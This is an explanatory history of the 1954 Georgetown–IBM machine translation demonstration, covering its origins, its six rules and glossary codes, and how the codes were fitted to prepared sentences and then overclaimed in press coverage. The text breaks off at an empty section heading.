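# Staged demonstrations and overclaiming in the history of machine translation

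## Why governments wanted machine translation

Machine translation is the use of computers to translate text from one human language into another. Research on it began in Britain and the United States in the late 1940s, when electronic computers were only a few years old. US government agencies came to pay for much of the research, chiefly because they wanted to read Russian. Most people first heard of machine translation in January 1954, when IBM and Georgetown University showed reporters a computer that turned about sixty prepared Russian sentences into English. Forecasts followed that general machine translation would arrive within three to five years. In 1966 ALPAC, a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences, reported that there was no useful machine translation and none in prospect.

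The 1954 event was a staged demonstration, meaning a public showing whose inputs, conditions or outputs the presenters choose or prepare. Most demonstrations involve some staging, which is not dishonest in itself. The problem is overclaiming, or asserting more about a system than the evidence presented can support. The early hopes for translating machines, and how little anyone had built, help explain how staging led to overclaiming.

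### Weaver's proposal

The idea gained backing through Warren Weaver, who directed the natural sciences division of the Rockefeller Foundation, a large private funder of research. In March 1947 he asked the MIT mathematician Norbert Wiener whether it was "unthinkable to design a computer which would translate". In their letters (Weaver and Wiener, 1947), Weaver said he would settle for inelegant but intelligible translations of scientific texts alone. He had guessed at wartime advances in codebreaking, and he proposed treating a Russian article as English text in code. Wiener thought the boundaries of words in different languages were too vague for any mechanical scheme. Weaver replied that even if every two-word combination from a 2,000-word vocabulary were counted as a separate word, the total would be only four million (2,000 × 2,000), which was not a large number for a modern computer.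 This addressed Wiener's side point about the many uses of "get" in simplified English, but not his main objection.

Two days after his first letter, Weaver met Andrew Booth, who was trying to get a computer built for the University of London. In Booth's recollection, quoted in Hutchins's chapter *The precursors and the pioneers*, Weaver told him that Americans were unlikely to pay for a British machine to do calculations, but might if Booth could find another use for it. Translation was one of the uses Booth had already considered, so from its first week the idea served partly as a reason to fund a computer.

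Weaver's twelve-page memorandum *Translation* (1949) presented the idea to a wider circle. It went to about 200 people according to the chapter, or about 30 according to Hutchins (1999), in *Warren Weaver Memorandum, July 1949*. Weaver compared translation to codebreaking, drawing on a story about a mathematician who deciphered a message without knowing that it was in Turkish. The mathematician recovered only the Turkish text, which someone who knew Turkish still had to read. Deciphering and translating are separate tasks, and researchers soon dropped the analogy.

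Weaver's suggestion that nearby words could settle a word's meaning lasted better. He wrote that a reader who sees a page through a slit one word wide cannot tell whether "fast" means "rapid" or "motionless", but that the meaning becomes clear once the slit is wide enough to show some number N of words on either side. He treated the size of N as a statistical question, and he stated his overall goal statistically too. He thought "perfect" translation was almost surely out of reach, but that a process that made "only X per cent" error, at a stated level of confidence, was almost surely attainable. He gave no value for X, since nobody had yet made any measurements.

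### The demand for Russian

Most American scientists of the period could read German or French with difficulty, but very few could read Russian, as Yngve (1956) noted, and expert translators were hard to find. Soviet science was growing fast, and the Cold War made ignorance of it look dangerous.

The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, whom MIT hired in 1951 to survey the prospects, found two demands for machine translation. The first was for accurate translations of scientific work. *The Present State of Research on Mechanical Translation* (Bar-Hillel, 1951) described a "log jam" in scientific translation that might be costing research millions of dollars a year, a guess for which he gave no calculation. The second was for quick scanning of the newspapers, journals and leaflets of actual or potential enemies, where a rough version might do. A machine could therefore be good enough for scanning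 but useless for scientific translation. The military had a direct interest in the research. In *Machine Translation*, Bar-Hillel (1953) thanked the Army's Signal Corps, the Air Materiel Command and the Office of Naval Research for support, alongside the Rockefeller Foundation.

Not everyone accepted that translators were scarce. At a conference in 1952, Leon Dostert, who had organised more interpreting than anyone else in the room, said that there was no shortage outside specialised fields, apparently because the workload adjusted to the number of translators available. A machine might translate the mass of specialised material that nobody was translating. Whether anyone needed that material in English remained unanswered until ALPAC took up the question.

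### What makes translation hard for a program

A computer can look words up in a stored bilingual dictionary, but the first difficulty is that most words have more than one equivalent. Bar-Hillel took a German sentence of 25 words and assumed, conservatively, two English equivalents for each. That gives 2²⁵, or about 33 million, candidate sentences. People choose the right equivalents from context without noticing. Abraham Kaplan of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation in California, tested how much context they need by giving people words from mathematics texts with a list of possible senses. Two neighbouring words on each side settled the sense nearly as well as the whole sentence did. This encouraged those who hoped to make Weaver's slit work, but Kaplan's subjects were people who understood what they read, so it was still unclear whether a program could use the same clues.

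Word order is the next problem. German splits some verbs and puts one part at the end of the sentence. Time's *Translation Trouble* repeated Bar-Hillel's example of "Paul gibt Trunkenheit vor" (Paul is feigning drunkenness), which becomes "Paul gives drunkenness before" when translated word for word.

Russian adds further difficulties. It has no word for "the" or "a", and it marks a noun's role by changing the ending, where English often uses a preposition. One of the 1954 sentences, in the Georgetown spelling, is "Obrabotka povishayet kachyestvo nyeftyi", which is word for word "processing improves quality oil". The English is "Processing improves the quality of crude oil." A program has to infer "of" from the last letter of "nyeftyi", although the same ending can also mean "to", and it has to add "the" with no corresponding word in the Russian.

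Bar-Hillel estimated that a dictionary of 10,000 well-chosen words would cover more than 90 per cent of the words in an average German text, but he warned against taking comfort from the figure. The missing words are the rare ones, which are hardest for a reader to guess and carry most of the information. A metallurgist would learn very little from an article on a new alloy if the program translated 99 per cent of it but not the name of the alloy.

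### Raw output and post-editing

Booth's collaborator was Richard Richens, a plant breeding specialist who edited a journal of abstracts. Their method covered only dictionary lookup. The machine looked for a word in its store and, if the word was missing, dropped the last letter and tried again until it found the longest stored stem. It then looked up the leftover ending in a separate list. Latin "amat" yields "love" and a note that the form is third person singular. They tried this by hand and with punched-card equipment on abstracts in plant genetics.

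One French abstract begins by saying that it is not surprising to find that growth hormones act on certain species. The procedure turned the opening into "v not is not/step astonish v of establish v that/which?" Each "v" marks something left untranslated, and the slash separates possible translations, because French "pas" means both "not" and "step". The text a machine prints, before any person corrects it, is called raw output. Correcting it is called post-editing, and the person who does it usually knows the source language.

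Bar-Hillel at first hoped for a post-editor who knew only English and the subject, since the aim was to reduce the need for people who could read both languages. Hutchins records in *Looking back to 1952* that Bar-Hillel also saw the danger in this, because some literal translations would make sense, "but the wrong sense", and an editor without the original could not tell. Hutchins adds that this has proved less of a danger in practice than people imagined, but that good quality does require checking against the original. If the checker must read Russian, the machine saves some of an expert's time but does not replace the expert. A reader shown a fluent page also needs to know whether it was post-edited before crediting the computer with any of it.

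The press was already claiming more than the research had achieved. In the spring of 1950 the London *News Chronicle* described Booth's program as an "electronic translator" whose operator could choose from a dozen or more languages and get Hungarian or Russian as fast as he typed French.

### The 1952 conference

Eighteen people, nearly everyone then active in the field, met at MIT from 17 to 20 June 1952. According to Hutchins, nobody had yet programmed a computer to translate anything. Booth and Richens had used punched cards. Victor Oswald and Stuart Fletcher had written instructions for analysing German sentences on SWAC, a computer in Los Angeles, but never ran them. The other work was mostly proposals, some of them odd. For example, Stuart Dodd, a pollster from Seattle, wanted to regularise English so that one would write "I will send he to she".

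Two participants wrote reports soon afterwards. Reynolds, an IBM engineer, wrote in *The Conference on Mechanical Translation* (1954) that Booth had obtained usable translations from twenty languages, including Albanian and Japanese. Reifler, a scholar of Chinese, admired the same work in *The First Conference on Mechanical Translation* (1952), but mentioned that some of the linguists had told him privately that they could not understand the samples. Neither man records a test of how much of the output readers could follow, so its usability remained a matter of opinion.

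Reynolds also reported that Oswald's special glossary for German brain surgery, tried on SWAC, gave translations that conveyed the meaning with better than 90 per cent success. This result depended "on the assumption that the problems of syntax and contextual modification", the two hard problems, had already been solved. Hutchins concludes from the published papers that the work was a simulation on paper, and the assumption makes that easy to believe. The optimism at the meeting was also conditional. Reynolds noted that engineers, linguists and philosophers each laid out the obstacles in their own field, and each agreed that adequate machine translation was near if the other two groups did their work.

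Stated aims were still modest. Bar-Hillel told the opening session that fully automatic translation was in general "practically excluded", even for scientific texts, and that he had in mind a partnership of brain and machine. But the discussion had turned to funding. According to Reifler, the engineers expected to build "pilot machines" within a few years, with small vocabularies and a limited stock of scientific text. These were meant to convince the public, and above all the foundations, that machine translation was possible, and so raise money for the research needed to achieve it. Duncan Harkin of the Department of Defense said his department would back a concrete proposal for a translation "and subsequent demonstration".

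### Dostert's experiment

Dostert took this up. He had been Eisenhower's interpreter during the war and had then set up simultaneous interpretation at the Nuremberg trials, where it worked although many had thought it would not. He installed a similar system at the United Nations. IBM donated the equipment both times; Dostert had been a friend of Thomas J. Watson, who built up the company, since the 1930s. From 1949 he ran Georgetown University's Institute of Languages and Linguistics, which trained linguists for government service. Hutchins describes him in *The first public demonstration of machine translation* as a strong advocate of practical solutions, with little patience for theory.

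Dostert came to MIT sceptical of machine translation but left convinced. He decided it would be better to run "an actual experiment, limited in scope", whose result would still bear on the wider question, than to try to solve a large part of the problem on paper. This was a sensible response to four days of speculation, because running even a small program exposes difficulties that a written proposal can ignore.

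At the conference, however, he had asked for more than an experiment. He wanted a pilot machine that would prove to the world "not only the possibility, but also the practicality" of machine translation. One success is enough to show that something is possible, but showing that it is practical requires knowing how often it succeeds and what it costs. Russian has no word for "the", for example, and one correct English sentence proves that a program can supply it. A few years later, Dostert's *Brief History Of Machine Translation Research* (1957) reported that Georgetown's rules for choosing between "the" and no article were right about 80 per cent of the time. If the errors fell independently, a passage with ten such choices would have all of them right about one time in nine (0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11), so anyone free to pick the passage could find one without errors to show.

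A rate also depends on the text used to measure it. Rules written to fit a set of sentences will do well on those sentences. Only unseen text, which the builders did not have when they made the system, shows how the rules would do on next month's Soviet journal. Dostert gave the 80 per cent for "the corpus tested" and did not say whether the people who wrote the rules had worked from it.

A pilot machine could be either a prototype or a showcase system. A prototype is a first version of a working product, which its builders expect to enlarge and repair until it becomes that product. A showcase system is a program built to display an idea, and it may have to be thrown away before the real work starts. Both can print the same sentence in a demonstration. The pilot machines that Reifler described were showcases because they were limited in scope and meant to win over funders, regardless of what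 their builders hoped to make of them later.

Early in 1953 Dostert consulted linguists and engineers, who told him that machine translation was feasible, and then went to Watson. IBM was only beginning to develop computers for non-military uses, and the two men agreed to collaborate on its new 701 model. Dostert chose to work with Russian. Reifler had argued for Chinese because he thought its regular grammar would make the first machine simpler and cheaper, but he conceded that certain government agencies might pay more readily for Russian.

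## How the 1954 Georgetown–IBM system produced its sentences

Dostert gave the linguistic work to Paul Garvin, a Czech-born linguist at his institute who knew Russian well. Peter Sheridan, an IBM mathematician, did the programming. IBM disclosed the order in which they worked, which matters for judging the result. According to its press release for the event, *701 Translator* (1954), the linguists first formulated six rules for translating, then wrote out sentences in Russian, and only then worked out how to place codes in a Russian–English glossary so as "to lead to the proper English translation".

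Before running the scheme on the IBM 701, the researchers tested it by hand. They gave the sentences, a set of cards and written instructions to government officials and others in Washington who knew no Russian, and these people produced the correct English by following the instructions. Macdonald (1954), in *Language Translation by Machine*, put the time at about five minutes a sentence. The 701 later took five to eight seconds. Looking back on the project, Garvin (1967), in *The Georgetown-IBM Experiment of 1954*, wrote that the run on the 701 "showed nothing about translation beyond what was already contained in the verbal rules". The rules and many of the codes are in print, so anyone can repeat the exercise by hand.

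IBM counted "more than sixty" sentences, but newspapers and magazines of the time printed only twelve. Garvin later listed 49 in Russian, without their English translations, along with 137 of the roughly 250 glossary entries. Eleven more survive in English because ALPAC reprinted them. Hutchins, who worked out the missing English from the rules and glossary entries, counts 65 sentences, or 61 after merging near-duplicates, which fits IBM's figure. Sheridan's *Research in Language Translation on the IBM Type 701* (1955) reports 200 sentences at the demonstration itself. However, the Globe and Mail's *Electronic Translations Possible in Five Years* (1954), based on an interview with Sheridan a month after the event, reported that the machine "eventually" translated 200, so the total may include other runs.

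Most of the surviving sentences are about chemistry and vary a few patterns, as in "They prepare TNT out of coal", "TNT is prepared out of coal" and "They produce starch out of potatoes". The others are on general subjects, and most of them, such as "A military court sentenced a sergeant to deprival of civil rights", follow a pattern that no other surviving sentence uses.

### The dictionary and its codes

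Some of the 250 entries are whole Russian words and others are stems or endings. For example, "polyityichyeskyix" (political) is entered as the stem "polyityichyesk-" and the ending "-yix". To look up a word, the program goes to the entries with the same initial letter and compares them with the word character by character. If no whole word matches, it splits the word into a stem and an ending, much as Booth and Richens had done with punched cards.

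Each entry has one or two English equivalents. An equivalent can be blank, in which case the program prints nothing. Translating a sentence therefore consists of choosing an equivalent for each entry and deciding whether to swap that entry with its neighbour.

Even this small dictionary took up much of the 701's magnetic drum storage. Macdonald gave its size as 6,000 storage cells, and Sheridan described the drums as holding 8,192 (4 × 2,048). Sheridan thought the 701 might manage a dictionary of about 500 words, but that a larger one would need a different computer. The program had about 2,400 instructions.

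Garvin's codes follow a system. A code that starts with 1 makes the program apply a rule at that entry, and the second digit is the rule's number. A code that starts with 2 is a flag that the program looks for when it applies a rule at a neighbouring entry. Its second digit is also the rule's number, and a third digit, if there is one, gives the equivalent to choose. So 121 means "apply rule 2 here", and 222 means "if rule 2 applies at a neighbouring entry, choose that entry's second equivalent". Three asterisks in place of a rule code mean there is nothing to decide. Each entry has room for one rule code, one three-digit flag and one two-digit flag.

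### The six rules

Macdonald printed the rules in full a month after the demonstration. In plainer words, they are as follows.

| Rule | Rule code | What the program checks | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | Does the whole word before this one carry flag 21? | If yes, it swaps the two translations. If no, it keeps the order. It uses equivalent I in both cases. |
| 2 | 121 | Does the next entry, which may be this word's own ending, carry 221 or 222? | 221: equivalent I. 222: equivalent II. |
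| 3 | 131 | Does any part of the word before this one carry flag 23? | If yes, it uses equivalent II and keeps the order. If no, it uses equivalent I and reverses the order. |
| 4 | 141 | Does any part of the word before this one carry 241 or 242? | 241: equivalent I. 242: equivalent II. |
| 5 | 151 | Does any part of the word after this one carry flag 25? | If yes, equivalent II. If no, equivalent I. |
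| 6 | *** | Nothing | It uses equivalent I and keeps the order. |

No rule used anything beyond the word immediately before or after, and none referred to nouns, verbs, subjects or objects. As Hutchins points out, the program did no grammatical analysis, and any grammar in the system was in Garvin's choice of where to put the flags.

Rule 3 shows how much Garvin could do this way. The program has to turn a Russian ending into "of" or "by" and put that word before the noun. But if the Russian already has a preposition, the program should add nothing for the ending, or the English will have two prepositions. Garvin therefore put flag 23 on prepositions. He also put it on adjective endings, because an adjective and its noun both carry the ending and English needs only one "by". In "xyimyichyeskyim putyem", the adjective and its ending become "by chemical". The flag on that ending then stops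 the program from adding another "by" for the noun's ending, so the result is "by chemical method".

This was an efficient solution to half of a real problem. The program decided whether an ending needed a preposition, but not which one. Garvin had assigned each ending a single preposition, the one that "impressionistically seemed the most frequent".

### One sentence, entry by entry

Macdonald and Sheridan both printed the codes for the sentence "Vyelyichyina ugla opryedyelyayetsya otnoshyenyiyem dlyini dugi k radyiusu". The program splits the sentence's eight words into thirteen entries.

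| Entry | Equivalent I | Equivalent II | Rule code | Flags | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| vyelyichyina | magnitude | none | *** | none | Prints "magnitude" |
| ugl- | coal | angle | 121 | 25 | The next entry, "-a", carries 222, so "angle" |
| -a | of | blank | 131 | 222, 25 | No 23 on the word before, so "of", placed before "angle" |
| opryedyelyayetsya | is determined | none | *** | none | Prints "is determined" |
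| otnoshyenyi- | relation | the relation | 151 | none | The next word, "dlyini", carries 25 on its ending, so "the relation" |
| -yem | by | blank | 131 | none | No 23 on the word before, so "by", placed before "the relation" |
| dlyin- | length | none | *** | none | Prints "length" |
| -i | of | blank | 131 | 25 | No 23 on the word before, so "of", placed before "length" |
| dug- | arc | none | *** | none | Prints "arc" |
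| -i | of | blank | 131 | 25 | No 23 on the word before, so "of", placed before "arc" |
| k | to | for | 121 | 23 | The next entry, "radyius-", carries 221, so "to" |
| radyius- | radius | none | *** | 221 | Prints "radius" |
| -u | to | blank | 131 | none | The word before, "k", carries 23, so nothing |

The program therefore prints "Magnitude of angle is determined by the relation of length of arc to radius."

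The choice between "coal" and "angle" impressed reporters. Ubell (1954), in *It's all done by machine*, the New York Herald Tribune's front-page story, used it to show readers how the rules determined a word's meaning. The example is weaker than it seems because the program created the ambiguity. Russian has two separate words, "ugol" for angle and a similar one, with a soft final consonant, for coal. Their forms in this position are "ugla" and "uglya", which a Russian reader would not confuse. The program cut off their endings, leaving the same stem, "ugl-", and rule 2 then used those endings to choose the meaning. If Garvin had stored "ugla" and "uglya" whole, as he did "ugol", he would have needed no rule.

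The method also depends on someone having flagged the right endings. "By an angle" is "uglom" and "by coal" is "uglyem", but neither "-om" nor "-yem" is flagged 221 or 222 in the surviving glossary. Rule 2 as printed does not cover endings without either flag.

The rule that inserts "the" in "the relation" has a better linguistic basis. In English, the first of two nouns joined by "of" often needs "the". In Russian, the second noun takes a genitive ending, so Garvin put flag 25 on genitive endings, following a suggestion from the linguist A. A. Hill. The ending of "dlyini" (of length) therefore makes the system insert "the" before the preceding word, "relation".

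But this works only where an entry offers a choice between equivalents with and without "the". "Magnitude" is also followed by a genitive with flag 25, and good English would be "The magnitude of the angle", but its entry contains only "magnitude", so the flag has no effect. "Kachyestvo" (quality) has a second equivalent with "the", so the coal sentence correctly begins "The quality of coal".

A small change in a rule's wording can change the translation. When Garvin restated the rules in 1967, his version of rule 3 made the program look for flag 23 on an ending's own stem instead of on the word before. That looks like a slip, because his discussion describes the earlier rule. Followed literally, his version would turn the end of the example sentence into "to to radius".

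### Codes fitted to the sentences

Nothing described so far rules out a program that would also work on other sentences. The doubts arise because some entries have codes that make sense only for the sentence in which they appear.

The verb "yavlyayetsya" can mean "appears", in the sense of turning up, or roughly "is", which the glossary gives as "constitutes". In the surviving sentences, the words after the verb show which meaning applies. It means "constitutes" before a noun with an ending such as "-om", and "appears" before a phrase such as "for work". The program instead applies rule 4, which checks the word before the verb. Because "Vladimir" carries flag 241, the program selects "appears" and correctly produces "Vladimir appears for work late in the morning".

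Another sentence is "Nauka o kyislorodnix soyedyinyenyiyax yavlyayetsya vazhnim otdyelom xyimyiyi", translated as "The science of oxygen compounds constitutes an important section of chemistry". The subject of the verb "yavlyayetsya" is "nauka" (science), but Rule 4 cannot search back that far and checks "soyedyinyenyiyax" (compounds) instead. The stem of that word carries flag 242, so the program translates the verb as "constitutes". The translation is right, but it depends on a code attached to the wrong noun. Hutchins calls this "a bit of trickery" and thinks Garvin would have agreed.

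As a result, the rules can mistranslate new sentences made from the same glossary. "Vladyimyir yavlyayetsya vazhnim faktorom" means "Vladimir is an important factor", and every part of it is in the entries that Hutchins reprints from Garvin, but the rules give "Vladimir appears an important factor". Changing Vladimir's flag to 242 would correct this sentence but turn the one about his work into "Vladimir constitutes for work late in the morning". No flag on Vladimir works for both sentences, because the correct translation of the verb depends on the words after it.

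Each word flagged 241 came before a word that needed its first equivalent in some demonstration sentence, and each word flagged 242 came before one that needed its second. The flags do not seem to stand for any property of the words themselves. In the surviving glossary, Vladimir shares 241 with roads, houses, TNT and dynamite, and troops and a fighter share 242 with science, law and the adjective "chemical".

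The entry for "target" is odder still, because it works for one term and hardly anywhere else. Russian gunners call a certain angle "ugol myesta tsyelyi", literally "angle of place of target", and the English term is "angle of site". To get this, Garvin gave the stem "tsyel-" two equivalents, "target" and a blank, with rule 3 to choose between them, and put flag 23 on "myest-" (place). The system then correctly omits the word for target. But prepositions also carry flag 23, so it would omit the word after them too, and "to the target" would come out as only "to" or "for". After a word without the flag, rule 3 would print "target" in front of that word.

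Even some of the listed sentences need conflicting glossary entries. The verb "stroyatsya" means "are constructed" in "Houses are constructed out of brick" and "line up" in "Troops line up in wedge formation". The verb needs flag 25 in the sentence about houses, because "doma" can also mean "at home" and rule 5 selects "houses" only if it finds that flag. In the sentence about troops it needs flag 23, so that "klyinom" is translated as "in wedge formation" and not "by a wedge". An entry has room for only one of these flags, and the surviving glossary has 25, so the printed rules would produce "Troops by a wedge line up". No report from 1954 gives the English output for this sentence, so the glossary used then may have been different, or the system may never have translated the sentence well.

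### What the sentences left out

Michael Zarechnak, who worked in the Georgetown group, later listed what the test material had avoided. Hutchins reports that the Russian sentences contained no negatives, no questions and no sentences with more than one clause. Nearly all the verbs were in the third person.

These were not gaps that a bigger dictionary could fill, as one of the chemistry patterns shows. "Kraxmal virabativayut yiz pshyenyitsi" means "They produce starch from wheat". It is not among the surviving sentences, but its words and endings are all in the glossary. "Kraxmal" (starch) carries flag 21, "virabativayut" (they produce) has rule code 110, and rule 1 swaps them. The output is "They produce starch out of wheat", which is correct apart from the stiff "out of". (The 1954 reports have "from" where Garvin's later glossary has "out of".)

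The Russian word for "not", "nye", stands directly before the verb. If someone adds it to this sentence, the word before "virabativayut" becomes "nye" instead of "kraxmal", so rule 1 finds no flag 21 and leaves the order unchanged. The result is "Starch not they produce out of wheat". To print "They do not produce starch", the program would have to look past a word and move more than two items, and none of the six rules does either.

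Articles were a difficulty, and almost any English text needs some, but Garvin kept them few. Rule 5 supplied "the" before "relation", "quality" and "price". Elsewhere the article was part of the dictionary entry. The stem for "market" had only "the market" as its equivalent, so the program could never write "a market". In the dictionary extract that Macdonald printed, the only equivalent of "nauka" is "a science". This suggests that the sentence about oxygen compounds began with "A science", and that the more natural "The science" comes from Garvin's later glossary.

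Garvin also stored each verb form he needed as a whole word, although Russian verbs change their endings for person, number and tense. The Russian words for "they prepare" and "is prepared" are separate entries with no link between them, and the system would find no match for a form he had not stored.

At least one entry covered more than its sentence required. Russian often leaves out pronouns, so Garvin gave "pyeryedayem" two equivalents, "we transmit" and "transmit", and had rule 3 choose "transmit" if the Russian already had the word for "we". The only surviving sentence with this verb includes that word, so the demonstration never needed "we transmit". Garvin was evidently thinking about other sentences too, at least some of the time.

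### Was the demonstration fixed?

Other research groups were scornful. They disliked learning about research from newspapers, thought the system was obviously incomplete, and suspected that the computer had stored some of the "translations" as whole sentences and merely retrieved them. Hutchins (2004), in *The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954*, asked whether the experiment was "fixed, a deception".

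The evidence indicates that the machine did what the audience was told it did. Ubell reported that IBM's engineers assured the audience there was no "pint-sized bilingual Russian" inside. The presenters' assurance is weak evidence, but he also reported that random errors shut the 701 down twice during the showing, which suggests a live run. Better evidence is that applying the published codes by hand produces the published translation. Christine Montgomery, who wrote a memoir of Garvin and his colleagues, defended the experiment on these grounds. Hutchins quotes her as saying that "the program ran, the translation was generated according to the program".

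Hutchins accepts her defence only for the chemistry sentences, and thinks the program did retrieve the others whole. This goes too far, because the program assembles "Magnitude of angle", one of the general sentences, from thirteen entries, several of which it also uses in sentences about coal. But the suspicion was close to the truth, since a flag that exists only to make one sentence come out right puts that sentence's translation in the glossary almost as surely as storing the English text would.

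Garvin himself conceded most of this. He wrote that where the program lacked the rule needed to make the right choice, "a translation appropriate to the input sentences was arbitrarily placed into the glossary". He still considered the test realistic, because any translation program has to choose between equivalents and arrange them. He had also assumed that later rules could handle the cases he had settled arbitrarily, and that they would not disrupt the existing rules.

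The disagreement depends mainly on that assumption, because the six rules were the beginning of a translation program only if it holds. The sentences about Vladimir count against it, since they need a rule that checks what follows the verb, and such a rule would replace the existing code, not add to it. There is stronger evidence from Georgetown itself. When Dostert had money for a full project, his new team had the most to gain from reusing the 1954 coding, but they studied it for a few months and then abandoned it.

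Garvin's claim holds for part of the material. Hutchins distinguishes the chemistry sentences from the general ones. The chemistry patterns would accept new nouns, as the starch sentence does, but they covered only a small part of what chemists write. For the general sentences, the linguists had made the dictionary entries and codes specially for the demonstration. These limits fit Hutchins's verdict that the system was a showcase and not a prototype.

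The published descriptions stated the system's limits. IBM's release gave the size of the vocabulary and the number of rules, and Macdonald told his readers that the sentences stayed "within the vocabulary and the linguistic constructions planned for". But the builders overclaimed when they explained what the results meant. Sheridan wrote that the method "can be applied almost universally". A year after the event, according to Hutchins, Dostert described the output as "spontaneous, authentic, and clear translation". It was clear enough, but "spontaneous" is hard to reconcile with the linguists having placed the codes after writing the sentences. IBM's choice of examples also contributed to the exaggeration, since the three full sentences quoted in its press release were all general ones, about thoughts and speech, the magnitude of an angle and international understanding.

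## How the press and the sponsors read the 1954 demonstration

IBM publicised the demonstration with a press release that many of the subsequent reports drew on or copied outright. In the release, IBM called the result "an unqualified success" and wrote that the 701 had translated more than sixty sentences, all of them "smoothly". Dostert told the invited scientists and officials that the experiment had "definitely established" that translation by computer was feasible. He conceded that nobody could yet put a Russian book in at one end and get an English book out at the other, but predicted that "five, perhaps three years hence" computer translation "in important functional areas of several languages may well be an accomplished fact".

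This was a fairly careful forecast. The phrase "may well be" allows for failure, and Dostert probably meant technical subjects by "functional areas", since he expected to start with a separate dictionary for each. The forecast was also hard to test, because he did not say how good the translations would be.

By the next morning, press coverage had lost most of the earlier caution. Ubell reported in the New York Herald Tribune that the scientists hoped to see machines "freely translating all languages" within a few years. Three days later, Kenny (1954) wrote in the Christian Science Monitor article *Robot translates nimbly* that IBM and Georgetown expected this, and "with equal aplomb and dispatch" in every language. Both reports expanded "several languages" to all languages, and Kenny also presented the hope as an expectation. The reporters may not be to blame, since both could have been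 repeating remarks made at the event, and Kenny also printed Dostert's more careful words further down.

The New York Times's front-page story, *Russian is turned into English by a fast electronic translator* (Plumb, 1954), and Newsweek's *The Bilingual Machine* (1954) both give the figure of three to five years, but they apply it to different machines.

| Report | Whose forecast | What would be ready | When |
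|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Dostert | Translation in important areas of several languages | "five, perhaps three years" |
| Plumb | Cuthbert Hurd, head of applied science at IBM | A computer designed for translating, with Georgetown's linguistic work finished | Three to five years |
| Ubell, Newsweek | Dostert | Machines that read printed Russian, so that nobody has to type it | Possibly three to five years |
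| Kenny | IBM and Georgetown | "Brains" translating all languages | A few years |

The newspapers gave forecasts for building a new computer and for finishing the linguistic work with the same confidence. IBM's engineers had some basis for the first forecast, because they had just built a computer, but nobody had a comparable basis for the second.

### "No foreseeable limits"

Plumb wrote that the system had a vocabulary of only 250 words so far, but that there were "no foreseeable limits" to the number of words it could store or languages it could translate. In London, The Times' *Language Machine Demonstration* (1954) reported "no practical limit". Hurd told Plumb that the 701 could store roughly a million five-letter words, while the largest Webster's dictionary had 600,000 entries.

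This is hard to reconcile with Sheridan's estimate that the 701 might handle a dictionary of about 500 words. Hurd may have been counting magnetic tape, which held much more than the drums but was far slower to search.

The claim about languages confused the computer with the program. Kenny wrote that the 701 would not "blink an additional red light" if someone gave it another language. That was true of the 701, which would run any program that fitted, but the glossary and its codes were specific to Russian. Dostert and Garvin similarly overgeneralized when they told Plumb that they had picked Russian because it was difficult, and that a system able to translate it "could handle anything". Their system had translated some sixty Russian sentences, which did not show that it could translate Russian in general.

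Dostert also said that the machine would reject incoherent statements and ring a bell, and Canadian Machinery and Manufacturing News (1954) was still repeating this in May. A program can easily stop at a word missing from its dictionary, which would explain a bell for misprints. But none of the six rules tests whether a sentence makes sense. The Russian words for "is produced", "Vladimir" and "out of" are all in the surviving glossary, and none of them requires choosing between translations or swapping words, so typing them in that order would produce "Is produced Vladimir out of".

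### One hundred rules for 20,000 words

Dostert estimated in the release that scientific and technical literature in general might need as many as a hundred rules, and IBM added that the first six would "remain basic". Reporters at the event got a fuller estimate, which Ubell reported as 100 rules for 20,000 words. Hutchins found that nearly all the journalists repeated this estimate, and he wonders how confident Dostert was in such guesses.

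Dostert's estimate allowed for only about 17 times as many rules to handle a vocabulary 80 times larger. The six rules work on neighbouring words, so one rough measure of their task is the number of possible ordered pairs of words. That number would grow 6,400-fold, from 62,500 with 250 words (250 × 250) to 400 million with 20,000. Each rule would have to cover about 4 million pairs on average, up from about 10,000.

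This is an illustration, not an estimate of how many rules Russian needs. Most of the pairs would never occur in real text, and a good rule of grammar covers thousands of words that behave alike, which is presumably what Dostert was counting on. But a flag that worked for one of Garvin's sentences could cause an error in another, and the demonstration could not have revealed many such conflicts, because sixty sentences of six words each contain only 300 neighbouring pairs, less than half of one per cent of the 62,500.

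Weaver had done the same sum for 2,000 words in 1947 and was reassured that the answer was only four million. But he was considering what a computer could store, whereas at Georgetown a linguist had to work out the codes. John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories, who chaired ALPAC, drew the opposite lesson from the following decade. In a statement at the front of ALPAC's report, *Language and Machines* (National Academy of Sciences, 1966), he wrote that small-scale experiments and miniature models of language had proved "seriously deceptive". He thought the real problems appeared only above a certain size of grammar, dictionary and text.

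### What impressed the reporters

Many of the accounts mention that the young woman at the keyboard knew no Russian. Chemical and Engineering News' *Electronic Brain Translates Russian* (1954) told chemists that even a typist without "know-how in any language" could work the machine. Her ignorance of Russian shows that she was not translating the sentences herself. But the knowledge of Russian was in the glossary, and the officials in Washington who had worked through the instructions by hand knew no Russian either. The demonstration would have been much more impressive if the linguists had not known the sentences beforehand. Ubell, Plumb and Kenny do not mention anyone in the audience offering a sentence.

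The speed impressed people too, although IBM gave two figures for it, two and a half lines a second and a sentence every six or seven seconds. The first figure probably describes only the printer, since at that rate the 701 would have printed about sixteen lines in the time it took to translate one sentence. Chemical Week's *Polyglot Brainchild* (1954) used the faster figure. Newsweek timed a sentence at nine seconds and reported that experts found the 701 "disappointingly slow".

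The choice of examples did more to mislead readers. Seven of the twelve sentences that newspapers and magazines printed were on general subjects, although most of the material was about chemistry. Hutchins explains that readers could judge the English of a general sentence more easily than that of a sentence about nitroglycerine. IBM had encouraged this with the three general examples in its release, which nearly all the newspapers used. Kenny thought that the presenters had brought in politics and law "just to give the electronics a real workout". But the program's codes were written to fit each sentence, so a sentence about politics was no harder for it than one about coal. The general sentences were the least representative, since only the chemistry patterns could be extended to new text.

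Chemical Week reported that the 701 had gone on to a second sentence "to prove that it was no accident". But the linguists had prepared both sentences, so the second success was weaker evidence against luck than it would have been if someone else had picked the sentence.

At least one prediction seems to have come from a reporter. Just after Dostert's estimate of 100 rules, Ubell wrote that the machine would one day translate a Russian sentence about a woman who "taxied her plane on the apron" before going home to her housework, choosing the right senses of "taxi" and "apron". He attributed this to no one, and Hutchins, who found it in no other report, thinks it was probably Ubell's own. The example supports him, because the double meanings are English ones. Russian has different words for a kitchen apron and the apron of an airfield, so a program translating from Russian would not have to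 choose between them. Garvin, who knew Russian well, is unlikely to have suggested it.

### Why the caveats had so little effect

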